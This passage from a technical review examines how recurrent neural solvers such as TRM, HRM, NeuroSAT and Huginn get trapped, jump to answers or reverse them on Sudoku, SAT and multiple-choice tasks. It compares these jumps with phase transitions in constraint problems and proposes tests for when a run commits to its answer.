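Selection partly explains that difference. The fractal-basins study dropped a map from its statistics if fewer than 90% of the starting states reached the network's final answer, or if more than 1% of the runs were still changing at the iteration limit. These rules make sense for measuring settling times, but they exclude the cases in which lasting traps would be common. One of the study's Sudoku networks had also been trained with random starting states, to encourage every run on a puzzle to end in the same place.

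Efstathiou and Balwani favour the explanation that TRM falls into lasting traps. Their workshop paper, *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, uses a sparse autoencoder, which describes a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of many. On Sudoku-Extreme, TRM formed initial hypotheses early, and the features then settled into roughly periodic patterns that mostly stabilised the answer instead of improving it. Runs diverged within the first steps and descended into local minima that depended on the starting state. Failed runs levelled off at stable attractors with high loss. Adding noise to the initial answer and making more attempts let the network escape.

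*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) calls that escape experiment a proof of concept on a subset of Sudoku-Extreme, though it reports similar basins in TRM on several kinds of puzzle. The success of new attempts also shows only that the starting state matters, because a new starting state would help a slow run as well as a trapped one.

The most direct evidence comes from *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, which examined 4,320 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles that one MLP-based TRM still failed after a very long run. Only 239 of these runs (about 6%) had come to rest near a fixed point. Another 4,073 were moving irregularly, two were cycling, and six fitted no category.

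The 239 stationary runs do look trapped. The estimated spectral radius at the final state was below 1 in every run, with a median of 0.92, although the calculation had converged for only 128 of them. Each final state was then disturbed 16 times at each of seven strengths, the largest matching the size of the state itself, and the network ran for another 64 iterations. Every run ended with its original wrong answer, and none passed through a valid one. Many did not return to the same hidden state in that time, so one wrong answer can correspond to a large region of states.

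Adding a digit to the puzzle separated the two kinds of failure more clearly. The authors took digits that the network itself had proposed and looked at the cases where the digit happened to be correct. They ran the network on each extended puzzle for 512 iterations, either continuing from the failed state or starting again:

| Failed run | Solved by continuing | Solved by starting again |
|---|---|---|
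| At rest near a fixed point | 0% | 73.9% |
| Moving irregularly | 50.4% | 61.3% |

With one correct digit added, half of the attempts from moving states reached the solution, while none of the attempts from stationary states did. The extra digit changes the update, so this doesn't show that the moving runs would have escaped on the original puzzle. On that puzzle, even the strongest random disturbances led moving runs to a valid answer in only 0.13% of attempts, and almost all the disturbed runs returned to the region where they had been moving. The test for a return was lenient, because it allowed a distance as large as the region the recent path had covered.

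A run can therefore be trapped while its state keeps moving, because an attractor can be a whole region of states. A run inside such a region could have a flat, high loss for as long as it continues. This would reconcile Efstathiou and Balwani's stable attractors with the persistent runs that Krishna and colleagues saw, in which the state kept moving. The failed runs that keep moving also resemble Efstathiou and Balwani's runs in how early they go wrong. In the input-search study, which disturbed the proposed answer at different iterations, the chance of recovery dropped sharply after only two. The study used puzzles that the network fails, though, so the result is little evidence of when successful runs become committed.

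The proportion of failures caused by traps rather than delays also depends on the task. Running TRM longer fixed most of its failures on Sudoku-Extreme, but Illouz found that it fixed only 15.6% on Pencil Puzzle Bench, which contains several kinds of logic puzzle. Lasting traps could therefore explain up to 84.4% of the failures there, but at most 26.2% on Sudoku-Extreme. In the input-search study, much longer runs raised TRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 86.0% to 98.2% but left it at 91.6% on mazes, even with a checker that could pick out a valid answer from any iteration.

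If a run's hidden state is still changing, no finite number of iterations can rule out a later solution. A run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a solution at each iteration has a 95% chance of still being unsolved after 512 iterations and a 53% chance after 6,400.

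## Comparing the jump with phase transitions in search problems

Selsam and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for the moment when all of NeuroSAT's votes turn positive. Physicists and computer scientists already used it for the abrupt change in random logic formulas from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable as one adds clauses. People also use it for a network's sudden jump in accuracy during training. All three changes are abrupt, but they have little else in common.

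### Three meanings of one term

Pure water can stay liquid below 0°C until a first ice crystal forms, and then much of it freezes within seconds. The phase transition is the change in water's stable form, from liquid to ice, at 0°C. The freezing of one bottle is a separate event, because the temperature need not change at that moment and the timing depends partly on chance.

A phase transition, strictly defined, needs a control parameter, such as temperature, and an order parameter, which is a quantity that differs between the two sides of the transition. It also needs a large-size limit, in which the change becomes a true break instead of a steep slope.

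| Event | Control parameter | What changes | Large-size limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random formulas become unsatisfiable | Clauses per variable | Share of formulas with a solution | More variables at the same ratio |
| One run jumps to its answer | None, since only time passes | Confidence, or the number of violated clauses | None established |
| A network becomes accurate in training | The weights | Share of new problems solved | Not measured in the example below |

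During a NeuroSAT run, the formula and the weights stay the same and only the iteration number rises. The jump is therefore more like one bottle of water freezing than like water's phase transition at 0°C. The two could still be connected, since water only freezes suddenly because it has a phase transition, but a connection would need separate evidence.

### The satisfiability threshold

The standard test case is random 3-SAT. Every clause contains three different variables chosen at random, each negated with probability one half. With n variables and m clauses, the control parameter is the ratio m/n.

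A short calculation shows why a threshold exists. A random clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so on average 2ⁿ · (7/8)ᵐ assignments satisfy the whole formula. This average falls below one when m/n exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. Large formulas above that ratio almost never have a solution.

The actual threshold is about 4.26 clauses per variable, lower than the estimate based on the average number of solutions. At 100 variables and 428 clauses, the average is still about 190,000, yet roughly half of the formulas have no solution. A minority of formulas with enormous numbers of solutions keeps the average high.

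Cameron, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning*, locate the boundary for formulas of finite size with the approximation

m = 4.258 n + 58.26 n^(−2/3).

The boundary is at 4.38 clauses per variable for 40 variables, 4.29 for 100 and 4.26 for 600. It is also blurrier in small formulas and becomes a sharp threshold only as the number of variables grows.

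Solving effort also peaks at this threshold. Solutions are plentiful and easy to find when a formula has few clauses, and a solver soon runs into a contradiction when it has many. Near the threshold, a formula may have a few solutions or none, and partial assignments can look promising for a long time before they fail. At the threshold ratio, conventional solvers take about 10 milliseconds for 100 variables, several seconds for 300 and several hours for 600, according to Cameron and colleagues. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* cites Cheeseman and colleagues (1991) and Monasson and colleagues (1999) for the broader claim that constraint problems are often hardest at this kind of threshold.

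Sudoku has a similar peak in difficulty. *Problem Solving at the Edge of Chaos* (2018) studied random Sudokus of several sizes and found that they were hardest to solve at a critical number of given digits, with every solver tested. Published puzzles also fall near that number, although their designers had not aimed for it.

### Solutions that break into clusters

Before solutions disappear, they separate into clusters. Two solutions belong to the same cluster if one can be turned into the other by changing a single variable at a time while keeping the formula satisfied. The satisfiable four-clause formula from the first section has one cluster of two solutions, which both make a and c true and differ only in b. The variables a and c are frozen because they have the same value throughout the cluster, while b is free.

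Two clauses are enough to produce two clusters:

- a or b
- not a or not b

The solutions are "a true, b false" and "a false, b true". Changing either variable alone violates a clause, so no path of solutions connects them.

In large random formulas, the solution set first breaks into many well-separated clusters as the ratio m/n rises. At a higher ratio, every cluster has a large share of frozen variables, and moving between clusters requires changing a number of variables proportional to n. For random 3-SAT, *Optimization hardness as transient chaos in an analog approach to constraint satisfaction* (Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai, 2011) places this freezing at about 4.25, just below the satisfiability threshold. It reports that known local search methods fail or take exponential time beyond 4.21, and that methods based on survey propagation fail beyond 4.25. The second limit may have moved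 since, because *Order-to-chaos transition in the hardness of random Boolean satisfiability problems* (Sumi, Varga and colleagues, 2016) mentions a version of survey propagation with backtracking that solves some 3-SAT formulas past the freezing point.

Clusters matter for plateaus because an assignment that violates only one clause can still be far from every solution. A solver that has reached such an assignment may have to undo much of its work, and the number of violated clauses does not indicate this.

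### Why NeuroSAT's formulas lie at the boundary

NeuroSAT's generator adds clauses to a formula until it has no solution, so each training pair has one formula on either side of the point where that particular problem becomes unsatisfiable. The unsatisfiable formula would have a solution without the last clause added.

This also constrains the satisfiable partner. Every solution of the earlier clauses makes all the literals in the last clause false, so negating one of those literals gives a formula with exactly the same solutions as the earlier clauses. Each variable in the last clause has the same value in all of these solutions, so every satisfiable training formula has at least two variables with only one workable value.

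The figure of 4.26 doesn't apply to these formulas because their clauses vary in length. On average, a clause has 4.2 literals and rules out about 9% of assignments, compared with 12.5% in 3-SAT. That helps explain why a formula with 40 variables can take almost 200 clauses, or nearly five per variable.

This doesn't make the jump in a run a phase transition, because the boundary is a property of the formulas and the formula doesn't change during a run. The boundary does help explain why NeuroSAT had to learn something like search, since the training pairs leave few shortcuts. But a network can be trained on boundary formulas without jumping. Selsam and colleagues trained a version with a target for every literal, probably on similar formulas, and it had no discernible transition.

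Cameron and colleagues trained NeuroSAT's architecture on random 3-SAT at the threshold. It classified 79.1% of formulas correctly on average, over sizes from 100 to 600 variables. A feed-forward design, which has separate weights for each layer instead of repeating one update, did about as well, at 78.9%. This suggests that statistical features of a formula carry much of the information about whether it is satisfiable. A network that relied on such features could become more confident gradually, even on formulas at the threshold.

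### What other solvers do during a run

Conventional solvers offer a better comparison for a single run, because their rules are known.

A simple local search starts from a random assignment, picks a violated clause, changes one of its variables, and repeats this until no clause is violated. On hard formulas, the number of violated clauses typically drops quickly, hovers at a few, and reaches zero much later. The following chain of clauses shows how much can happen while it hovers:

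- x₁
- not x₁ or x₂
- not x₂ or x₃
- and so on, up to xₙ

The only solution makes every variable true. If the first k variables are true and the rest are false, exactly one clause is violated for any k less than n. When k is at least 1, the search changes one of that clause's two variables at random, so k goes up or down by one. When k = 0, the violated clause contains only x₁, so k goes up by one. Reaching the solution from k = 0 takes n² changes on average. With ten variables, that is 100 changes, and the number of violated clauses stays at 1 until the last change.

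A readout that responded to violated clauses would show a long plateau and then a jump, while one that responded to k would show an irregular walk that ends at 10. The search does make progress during the plateau, since at k = 9 it needs only 19 more changes on average. NeuroSAT's near-solutions would be consistent with either pattern. In the reimplementation by Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, the unsolved formulas had about three violated clauses on average, but this gives little indication of how far the run was from a solution.

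Belief propagation passes messages between variables and clauses to estimate, for each variable, the share of all satisfying assignments in which it is true. For the four-clause formula, the correct shares are 100% for a and c and 50% for b. *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota, 2024) explains how a procedure called decimation uses these estimates to solve a formula. Decimation fixes the variables with the most extreme estimates, runs belief propagation again on the shorter formula, and repeats until no estimate is extreme. A local search then completes the assignment.

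The messages may settle without producing an answer. In the two-cluster example, the correct shares are 50% for both a and b, which look like complete ignorance, yet fixing a to true determines b. A decimation run therefore becomes certain in steps, as the procedure forces each choice. NeuroSAT has no outside procedure that does this.

Belief propagation gives exact shares if the graph has no loops. Near the satisfiability threshold it starts to fail, which researchers often attribute to correlations between variables that lie far apart in the graph. Survey propagation adds a third value, "undecided", for variables that are not fixed within a cluster, which lets it find solutions to problems very close to the threshold, as Hůla and colleagues describe.

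### A continuous solver with chaotic transients

The solver that Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai designed resembles a recurrent network more closely, because it moves a vector of real numbers through a continuous space. Each variable i has a value sᵢ between −1 (false) and 1 (true). Each clause m has a cost Kₘ, which is 0 if the clause is satisfied and 1 if it is completely violated. For "a or not b", the cost is

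K = (1 − s_a)(1 + s_b) / 4.

Each clause also has a positive weight aₘ. The total energy is V = Σ aₘKₘ², and the solver follows two rules:

dsᵢ/dt = −∂V/∂sᵢ

daₘ/dt = aₘKₘ

The first rule moves the variables downhill on the energy. The second increases the weight of every unsatisfied clause. If a clause's cost stays at 1/4, its weight doubles about every 2.8 units of time. A run that gets stuck therefore changes the energy landscape until it can leave. For satisfiable formulas, the only attracting fixed points are solutions. For unsatisfiable ones, the motion never ends. HRM and TRM have no guarantee against getting stuck permanently.

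The decoded answer depends only on the signs of the sᵢ, so it changes whenever one of them crosses zero. It can become correct in an instant while the state moves smoothly. One can check the signs at any time and stop as soon as they give a solution, without waiting for the state to settle.

Runs that start close together stay close on easy formulas, but on hard ones they separate and follow irregular paths before each reaches a solution. This behaviour is called transient chaos. Sumi and colleagues measured it with the escape rate κ. If many runs start on the same formula, the share still searching after time t falls roughly as e^(−κt), so a small κ means a long search. In random 3-SAT, chaos sets in at a critical ratio of clauses to variables, and they classify this as a second-order phase transition, in which the order parameter grows continuously from zero. They found a similar change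 in 4-SAT but none in 2-SAT, which is easy to solve.

So this solver's behaviour has a phase transition, with the clause ratio as the control parameter. A single run reaching its solution is a separate event, which happens at a fixed ratio.

Near the threshold, at a ratio of 4.25, the rate at which formulas get solved fell with the number of variables n as roughly n^(−1.66). Doubling n therefore multiplies the search time by about 3.2, a surprisingly small increase for such a hard problem. However, the energy fluctuates by exponentially large amounts. *Noise resilience of deterministic analog combinatorial optimization solvers* (2025) explains that a digital simulation has to take ever smaller time steps to follow the chaotic motion, so its total running time still appears to grow exponentially. Iterations of a trained network are not directly comparable with the solver's continuous time,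 since each iteration takes a fixed amount of computation.

*The Chaos Within Sudoku* (Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai, 2012) applied the same solver to Sudoku, with more than 10,000 random starts per puzzle. The share of unsolved runs fell exponentially or faster for every puzzle, but at very different rates. For a typical puzzle rated easy, the rate κ was about 0.15, which corresponds to an average search of 6.5 time units. For Platinum Blonde, a famous hard puzzle, κ was 0.00026, or about 3,800 units. The published example run on Platinum Blonde reached the solution after only about 150 units, so a single run is weak evidence of the rate.

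The number of given digits did not determine how hard a puzzle was. Puzzles with 17 given digits, the minimum for a unique solution, were easier for this solver than the hardest puzzles with 21 or 22.

### A test on waiting times

If a solver keeps making fresh attempts, each with the same chance of success p, the share of runs still unsolved after k attempts is (1 − p)^k. Waiting times then follow an exponential distribution, so for any p, a quarter of the runs finish within 0.415 times the median and three quarters within twice the median.

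Krishna and colleagues don't test this, but their published counts for the attention network allow a rough check. The late puzzles, which the network solved only after its normal budget of 16 iterations, have a median first-solve time of 62, or 46 iterations past the budget. If each late puzzle had the same constant chance of being solved at every iteration after 16, that median would put the quartiles at iterations 35 and 108. The observed quartiles are 33 and 130, so the upper tail is longer than a single rate would produce.

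The puzzles that remained unsolved are a bigger problem. As the previous section noted, this rate would leave almost none at iteration 512, but 125 were left. A rate that leaves exactly 125 doesn't fit either. Of the 408 puzzles left at iteration 16, the network would then have solved only about 42 by iteration 62, but it solved about 142.

The solving rate falls as the runs continue:

| Iterations | Unsolved at the start | Solved | Rate per iteration |
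|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 32 | 408 | 68 | 1.1% |
| 33 to 62 | 340 | about 74 | 0.8% |
| 63 to 130 | about 266 | about 71 | 0.5% |
| 131 to 512 | about 195 | about 70 | 0.1% |

The MLP network shows the same decline, from about 1.6% per iteration just after the budget to 0.1% beyond iteration 100.

Differences in difficulty between the puzzles would explain this. If each puzzle has its own constant rate of being solved, those with high rates tend to be solved first, so the average rate among the rest falls even though no single rate changes. A gamma distribution can represent the spread of rates. When fitted to the counts at iterations 62 and 512, it predicts about 330 unsolved puzzles at iteration 32 and 205 at iteration 130, compared with actual counts of 340 and about 195. The fit is decent for a model with two free parameters, but it is a weak test because only two counts were left to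 check.

The difficulties would have to be specific to the network. In the attention model, persistent puzzles made up 20% of the second-lowest fifth of the Sudoku-Extreme ratings, the highest share of any fifth, and only 7 to 8% of each of the top two fifths. The continuous solver's escape rate, by contrast, correlates well with how hard people find a puzzle.

The calculation cannot distinguish a mixture from two other explanations. Some runs could be permanently trapped while the rest succeed at various rates. The chance of success could also decrease during each run, for example because a run that fails early moves into a region that is harder to leave. With only one run per puzzle, all three explanations would result in the same kind of table.

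Starting the network many times on each puzzle would help test whether the waiting times come from a mixture of rates. Exponential waiting times on each puzzle, with rates that differ between puzzles, would support a mixture, whereas a rate that falls within a single puzzle would not. A version of this test on the continuous solver supported a mixture, since its runs on each Sudoku were exponential or faster and the rates varied by orders of magnitude. Sumi and colleagues also found a wide, roughly lognormal spread of rates among random 3-SAT formulas with the same size and clause ratio.

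Even a clean exponential curve of waiting times would not prove that a run makes repeated attempts. In the one-number example from the first section, a small state triples at every iteration. If we draw its starting value uniformly between 0 and 1, a run is still below 1 after t iterations only if it started below about 3^(−t), which has a probability of about 3^(−t). The waiting times therefore have an exponential tail, although each run moves smoothly away from zero once, with no repeated attempts.

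Pooled data can also mislead by looking exponential when the underlying rates differ. Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai found a nearly exponential decline when they pooled 100,000 random formulas of the same size, with one run each. A mixture of very different rates cannot be exactly exponential, so the spread that Sumi and colleagues measured should eventually make such a curve deviate from an exponential. A nearly exponential decline over a limited range is therefore weak evidence for one shared rate.

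### Sudden gains during training

Ren and Liu use "grokking" to describe a late drop in error within a single HRM run. This is easy to confuse with grokking in the usual sense, which happens during training, while the weights are changing.

Among the recurrent solvers, the looped Transformer for linear equations in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* comes closest to grokking. Its accuracy rose abruptly when its wrong attractors turned into saddles. It was trained on many random systems and tested on new ones. The rise isn't clearly grokking, because the study does not report an earlier period in which the network had memorised its examples.

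The study calls the change a bifurcation, with the weights as the control parameter. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of fixed points as a parameter varies, and it can happen in a system of any size. In the one-number example, replace the 3 in the update by a number m:

F(s) = m s / (1 + 2s²).

If m is below 1, every run ends at zero, where the readout gives a wrong, unsure "no". Once m passes 1, zero repels nearby states and a new attractor appears on each side of it. Training that raised m from 0.9 to 3 would cause this bifurcation. A run at m = 3 can stay near zero at first and then jump to "yes" while m stays fixed.

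A network doesn't have to improve this way. Krishna and colleagues found that accuracy rose overall to 53.1% across 25 saved training stages of a second TRM attention network, with several temporary declines. Jumps within a single run therefore have to be measured separately from jumps during training.

### What would justify the physical term

A strict claim that the jump in a run reflects a phase transition would need at least three measurements.

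To resemble phase transitions, the jumps would have to sharpen as the problem size grows. A test could run the same network on formulas with, say, 40, 80, 160 and 320 variables and record the width of each jump relative to the length of the plateau before it. Width in iterations alone is not enough, because it cannot be less than one and because information needs more iterations to cross a larger graph. The share of literals whose votes jump in the same iteration would be a useful second measure.

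For the jump to match a phase transition in search problems, waiting times would have to peak near a critical ratio of clauses to variables, and the peak would have to become clearer in larger formulas. The second condition matters because a bifurcation in a tiny system also causes delays. In the one-number example, a small state takes about 6 iterations to grow a thousandfold at m = 3, about 72 at m = 1.1 and almost 700 at m = 1.01.

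The third requirement is an order parameter measured inside the network. A natural choice is the overlap between the current decoded assignment and the one the run eventually finds. The overlap is the share of variables that agree minus the share that disagree, so it is about 0 for an unrelated assignment and 1 at the solution. If 38 of 40 variables already agree before the jump, the overlap is 0.9, and the readout jumps while the assignment hardly changes. If the overlap stays near 0 until the jump, and this pattern becomes clearer as size increases, the comparison with physical phase transitions is much stronger.

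The studies of NeuroSAT, HRM and TRM discussed so far do not include this set of measurements. Selsam and colleagues did vary the problem size. In the 26 iterations used during training, NeuroSAT solved 70% of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables but under 10% of those with 200. Running it about four times longer raised the figure for 200 variables to 25%. Larger formulas take longer, but they also lie outside the training range, so poor generalisation could explain the delay. The looped Transformer's accuracy and basin entropy could serve as order parameters for training, but the published experiment uses systems of only one size.

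Ordinary Sudoku has no large-size limit because its grid is fixed at 9×9, which takes at most 729 yes/no variables to encode. Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai conclude that one cannot define a simple order parameter for it, as one can for random formulas. A test on HRM or TRM would need versions trained on larger grids, such as 16×16 and 25×25, whereas NeuroSAT accepts formulas of any size without modification.

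## Testing whether a decision is made at the jump

A jump in confidence looks like the moment when a run settles on its answer, but the curve alone cannot show that it is. Testing the idea requires a definition based on things one can measure. A run makes a discrete decision at iteration t if it meets these conditions:

- Shortly before t, small changes to the hidden state can alter the final answer.
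- Shortly after t, changes of the same size cannot.
- Much earlier than t, a simple classifier cannot predict the final answer from the hidden state.

Two rival explanations would produce the same curve. Evidence for the answer may build up gradually while the readout responds only above a threshold. Or the state may contain the solution many iterations earlier, in a form that the readout does not yet decode. Four tests can help separate these explanations:

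| Test | Decision at the jump | Gradual evidence | Early solution, late report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the final answer from earlier states | Fails until the jump | Improves steadily | Succeeds well before the jump |
| Disturb the state | Effect on the answer ends at the jump | Effect fades steadily | Effect ends well before the jump |
| Watch for reversals after the jump | Rare | Most likely just after the threshold | Rare |
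| Train a new readout | Jump stays where it was | Jump turns into a slope | Jump moves earlier |

The one-number example from the first section has a sharp jump but no decision. Its state is positive from the start and never changes sign, so a classifier that reads the sign predicts the final "yes" at iteration 0. The readout first favours "yes" at iteration 9. To redirect the run to the wrong attractor, a disturbance must push the state below zero, so it has to be larger than the state itself:

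| Disturbance | Last iteration at which it changes the final answer |
|---|---|
| −0.001 | 4 |
| −0.01 | 6 |
| −0.1 | 8 |
| −0.5 | 9 |

The disturbance needed to change the answer roughly triples at every iteration up to the ninth, so the iteration at which the run appears to commit depends on the size tested. Testing only −0.5 would put the commitment at the jump, while testing only −0.001 would put it five iterations earlier. A convincing test therefore uses several sizes and checks whether a wide range of them stop changing the answer at the same iteration.

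### Predicting the answer from earlier states

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict something from a network's hidden state while the network's weights stay fixed. To test whether the hidden state already contains the solution before the jump, researchers can record the state a set number of iterations before each run's jump, train the probe to predict the final answer on some puzzles, and test it on others.

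The score should count only the cells that will change at the jump. If 45 of 50 blank cells already have their final digit during the plateau, a probe that copies the current grid scores 90% without predicting any of the changes.

A probe can also succeed by solving the puzzle itself. A Sudoku's clues determine its solution, so a powerful enough probe could work it out from a state that contains only the clues. The backtracking program that Krishna and colleagues applied to TRM's logits is an extreme case, since much of its success came from its own search. One control is to train the same probe on the encoded puzzle, or on the states of an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang introduced another in 2019, which trains the probe on arbitrary labels to measure how much it can achieve by memorising. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of intermediate values in language models, builds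 on that control.

Sudoku runs that end with a wrong grid provide a stricter control. On these runs, a probe that solves the puzzle itself will predict the correct grid, while a probe that reads the answer the network has settled on will predict the wrong one. Running the same puzzle from several starting states that lead to different answers also distinguishes the two kinds of probe.

If the probe fails, it may be too weak to detect the solution. Rodrigues and Kang compared linear probes with small nonlinear ones on HRM. The nonlinear probes gained less than one percentage point on average on Sudoku, but up to 17.4 points on mazes for one of the two states. A failed linear probe is therefore stronger evidence against an early solution on Sudoku than on mazes.

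### Disturbing and swapping states

The second test adds noise to the state a few iterations before and after the jump, then lets the run continue. A variant, swapping, replaces the state with one from another run. If sensitivity to these changes drops abruptly at the jump, that would count against the idea that evidence builds up gradually. High sensitivity just before the jump would count against the idea that the network had already found the solution, because a state that held the solution securely should withstand small changes.

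The run disturbed early and the run disturbed late need the same number of iterations after the disturbance. Otherwise, the late disturbance can do more harm just because the network has less time to recover. In Sudoku, a disturbance during the plateau may delay the solution without changing it, so the experimenter has to record when the network first solves the puzzle as well as the final grid.

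A disturbance may also have no effect because the network rebuilds what was removed. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) edited the hidden states of two language models that repeat their layers. Ouro-2.6B applies all of its 48 layers four times. Each loop tended to reconstruct the original content, so an edit worked only if it was continued through every remaining loop. In Huginn, which repeats a block of four layers, edits acted only within about two iterations. Further tests indicated that Huginn keeps its content by continually recomputing it from the input. An edit may therefore fail to change the answer because it wore off, whether or not the run has made a decision.

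### Reversals and a new readout

Checking for reversals only requires running the network for longer. If the answer changes after the jump, the jump was not a final decision. But a stable answer doesn't establish that the decision was made at the jump, because the answer will also stay the same if the network accumulated evidence gradually and settled into an attractor, or if it computed the solution long before outputting it.

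The fourth test freezes the repeated update and trains a new readout on states from every iteration. The new readout is a single function, unlike a set of separate probes, so one can compare its curve directly with the original readout's. The test matters most for NeuroSAT, which was trained with a loss only at the last iteration, and less for HRM and TRM.

Like a probe, a new readout can solve the puzzle itself. It can also have the same limits as the old readout. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a "readout blind spot" in looped language models with 44 and 129 million parameters. Their readout rescales the state to a standard length, so the state's original length does not affect the current output, but it still affects later iterations. A new readout with the same rescaling would miss any information stored in the original length.

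*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a related method to follow language models through training. It decodes a fixed hidden state with readouts from other stages of training and compares the results with those of a linear probe. This separates what the state contains from what its own readout expresses. The same comparison would work within a single run, with readouts that specialise in different iterations.

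### What the interventions on HRM show

Rodrigues and Kang (September 2026) intervened most extensively on a recurrent puzzle solver. They ran HRM for all 16 segments, numbered 0 to 15, and either set one of its two states to zero, froze it, or swapped it for the state from another puzzle. Without intervention, HRM got 81.8% of cells right on 1,000 Sudokus. The swaps used 250 pairs of puzzles, on which HRM got 78.3% of cells right before the swap.

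| Intervention | Segment | Change in cell accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set slow state z_H to zero | 0 | −6.8 |
| Set slow state z_H to zero | 12 | −13.0 |
| Set slow state z_H to zero | 15 | −26.0 |
| Freeze z_H | From 4 on | −2.0 |
| Replace z_H with another puzzle's | 4 | −60.6 |
| Replace z_H with another puzzle's | 15 | −66.7 |
| Replace fast state z_L with another puzzle's | 4 | −2.3 |

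They interpret the growing damage from later zeroing as a sign that z_H accumulates the solution, but much of the trend could come from the shrinking time for recovery. A network that loses its state at segment 0 has nearly the whole run to recover, while one that loses it at segment 15 has a single segment. After zeroing at segment 15, HRM still gets 55.8% of cells right, not far below the about 61% that a Transformer without repetition reached in the same study.

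The freezing result adds little evidence about decisions, because the readout uses only z_H and so the output freezes too. The loss of 2.0 points is therefore the accuracy that HRM would have gained after segment 4. This small average gain is compatible with late jumps, since eight late solutions per 100 puzzles would produce it if each corrected 20 of the 81 cells at once.

The swaps are more informative. Replacing z_H with another puzzle's z_H moved the output towards that puzzle's constraints and even overwrote some of the given digits. HRM did not recover from a swap at segment 4, even with most of its run left, whereas it largely recovered from an early zeroing. The content of z_H clearly influences the answer strongly, but it already did so at the earliest segment tested, so this influence does not mark a change at the jump.

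The definition of a decision refers to small changes because a large enough change can overturn an answer that has already settled. On mazes, HRM usually settles on its route by the second segment, but replacing z_L with another maze's state at segment 4 or later still cut the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points.

All of these interventions took place at fixed segments, so the averages mix runs that had already jumped with runs that had not. A test of the jump itself would align the runs on their first-solve time and swap states between a solved and an unsolved run on the same puzzle.

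The Sudoku probes also don't show whether the network has a solution early, because they predict properties of the current grid. After the first segment, a linear probe could read the digit currently in a cell with 98.5% accuracy, but this doesn't show whether the final digit could be read that early. Another probe predicted whether the current digit was correct, and its accuracy rose from 71.3% to 82.5% over the run. But about 82% of HRM's final digits are right, so always answering "correct" would do about as well at the end of the run, unless the probe's sample had a different mix of right and wrong cells.

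For mazes, one probe did target the true solution, by predicting whether each cell lies on the shortest route. It was right for 98.2% of cells after the first segment, when most of HRM's own routes were still invalid. This is weak evidence of an early solution, because that accuracy still leaves about 16 wrong cells in a 900-cell maze, and a single wrong cell can break a route. Most cells also lie off the route, so a high score is easy to get.

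Erasing the probes' directions had done no more harm than erasing random ones, so Rodrigues and Kang looked for other features that the network might depend on. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on HRM's states, set 50 features to zero, and fed the reconstructed state back into the network. Cell accuracy on Sudoku fell by about 3.6 points when they removed the 50 most active features and by about 3.4 points when they removed 50 random ones. They conclude that HRM's computation is spread across the state.

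A simpler explanation is that most of the harm came from replacing the real state with an imperfect reconstruction, which happened in both conditions. By their own count, 1,799 of the 2,048 features were active less than 0.1% of the time or never. A random set of 50 from the whole dictionary would include about 44 of these, so removing it should hardly matter, yet the damage was similar in both conditions. Removing 32 features also did about three times as much damage as removing 64, which is hard to explain if the features themselves were responsible. The obvious control would be to feed back the reconstruction with no features removed.

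### Early answers that Huginn abandons

A network may jump towards one answer and later jump to another. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) looked for such reversals in Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two initial layers process the text, a repeated block of four layers follows, and two final layers produce the output. Huginn was trained with randomly chosen numbers of iterations, so the final layers can decode states from many different iterations.

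Cui and Ye's February 2026 study used 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each, covering facts, definitions, logic and arithmetic, along with deliberately misleading questions. Each question had three versions: one with plausible wrong options, one with obviously unrelated wrong options, and one with no correct option. They ran every version in 25 random answer orders, for 30 iterations each, and recorded each option's probability after every iteration.

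In Cui and Ye's main example, the model is told that starfish are not fish and asked how they are classified. The answer options start with roughly equal probabilities, then "fish" leads, and finally "echinoderm" overtakes it. Cui and Ye call this kind of reversal backtracking. They count it when one option leads for at least three iterations and a different one later leads for at least three and is the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases with plausible wrong options.

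The abandoned option was usually the wrong one closest in meaning to the question:

| Abandoned option | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| Wrong option most similar to the question | 72% |
| Second most similar | 22% |
| Least similar | 6% |

The paper compares the 72% with a chance level of 25%, based on four options. But the three shares in the table add up to 100%, so they cover only the wrong options, and the chance level should be 33%. The preference for the most similar wrong option is still strong.

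The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals. Cui and Ye also report that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal, and they attribute this to the revision. If 52% is the accuracy of those cases, a relative increase of 34% puts the others at about 39%. They probably don't mean 34 percentage points, since that would put the others at 18%, which is below chance. The comparison is between different questions, and the ones that produce reversals may differ in other ways. A better measure would be how often reversals replace a right answer with a wrong one, which the table does not include.

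Cui and Ye also found that Huginn adapted to the answer options. Its probabilities kept changing noticeably between iterations for 54% longer when the wrong options were plausible than when they were unrelated. Cui and Ye state in their abstract that easier options shorten this phase by 54%, but the figure in the text corresponds to a reduction of about 35%. When no option was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 iterations.

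The main weakness is that all the results are averages over the 25 answer orders. Suppose that in 10 of the 25 runs "fish" jumps to 100% at iteration 5 and stays there, while in the other 15 all four options stay at 25% until "echinoderm" jumps to 100% at iteration 12. On average, "fish" leads with 55% at iteration 8 and "echinoderm" leads with 60% at iteration 15, although no single run has reversed. If Cui and Ye counted reversals on averaged curves, as their description suggests, averaging could have produced some of the 32%.

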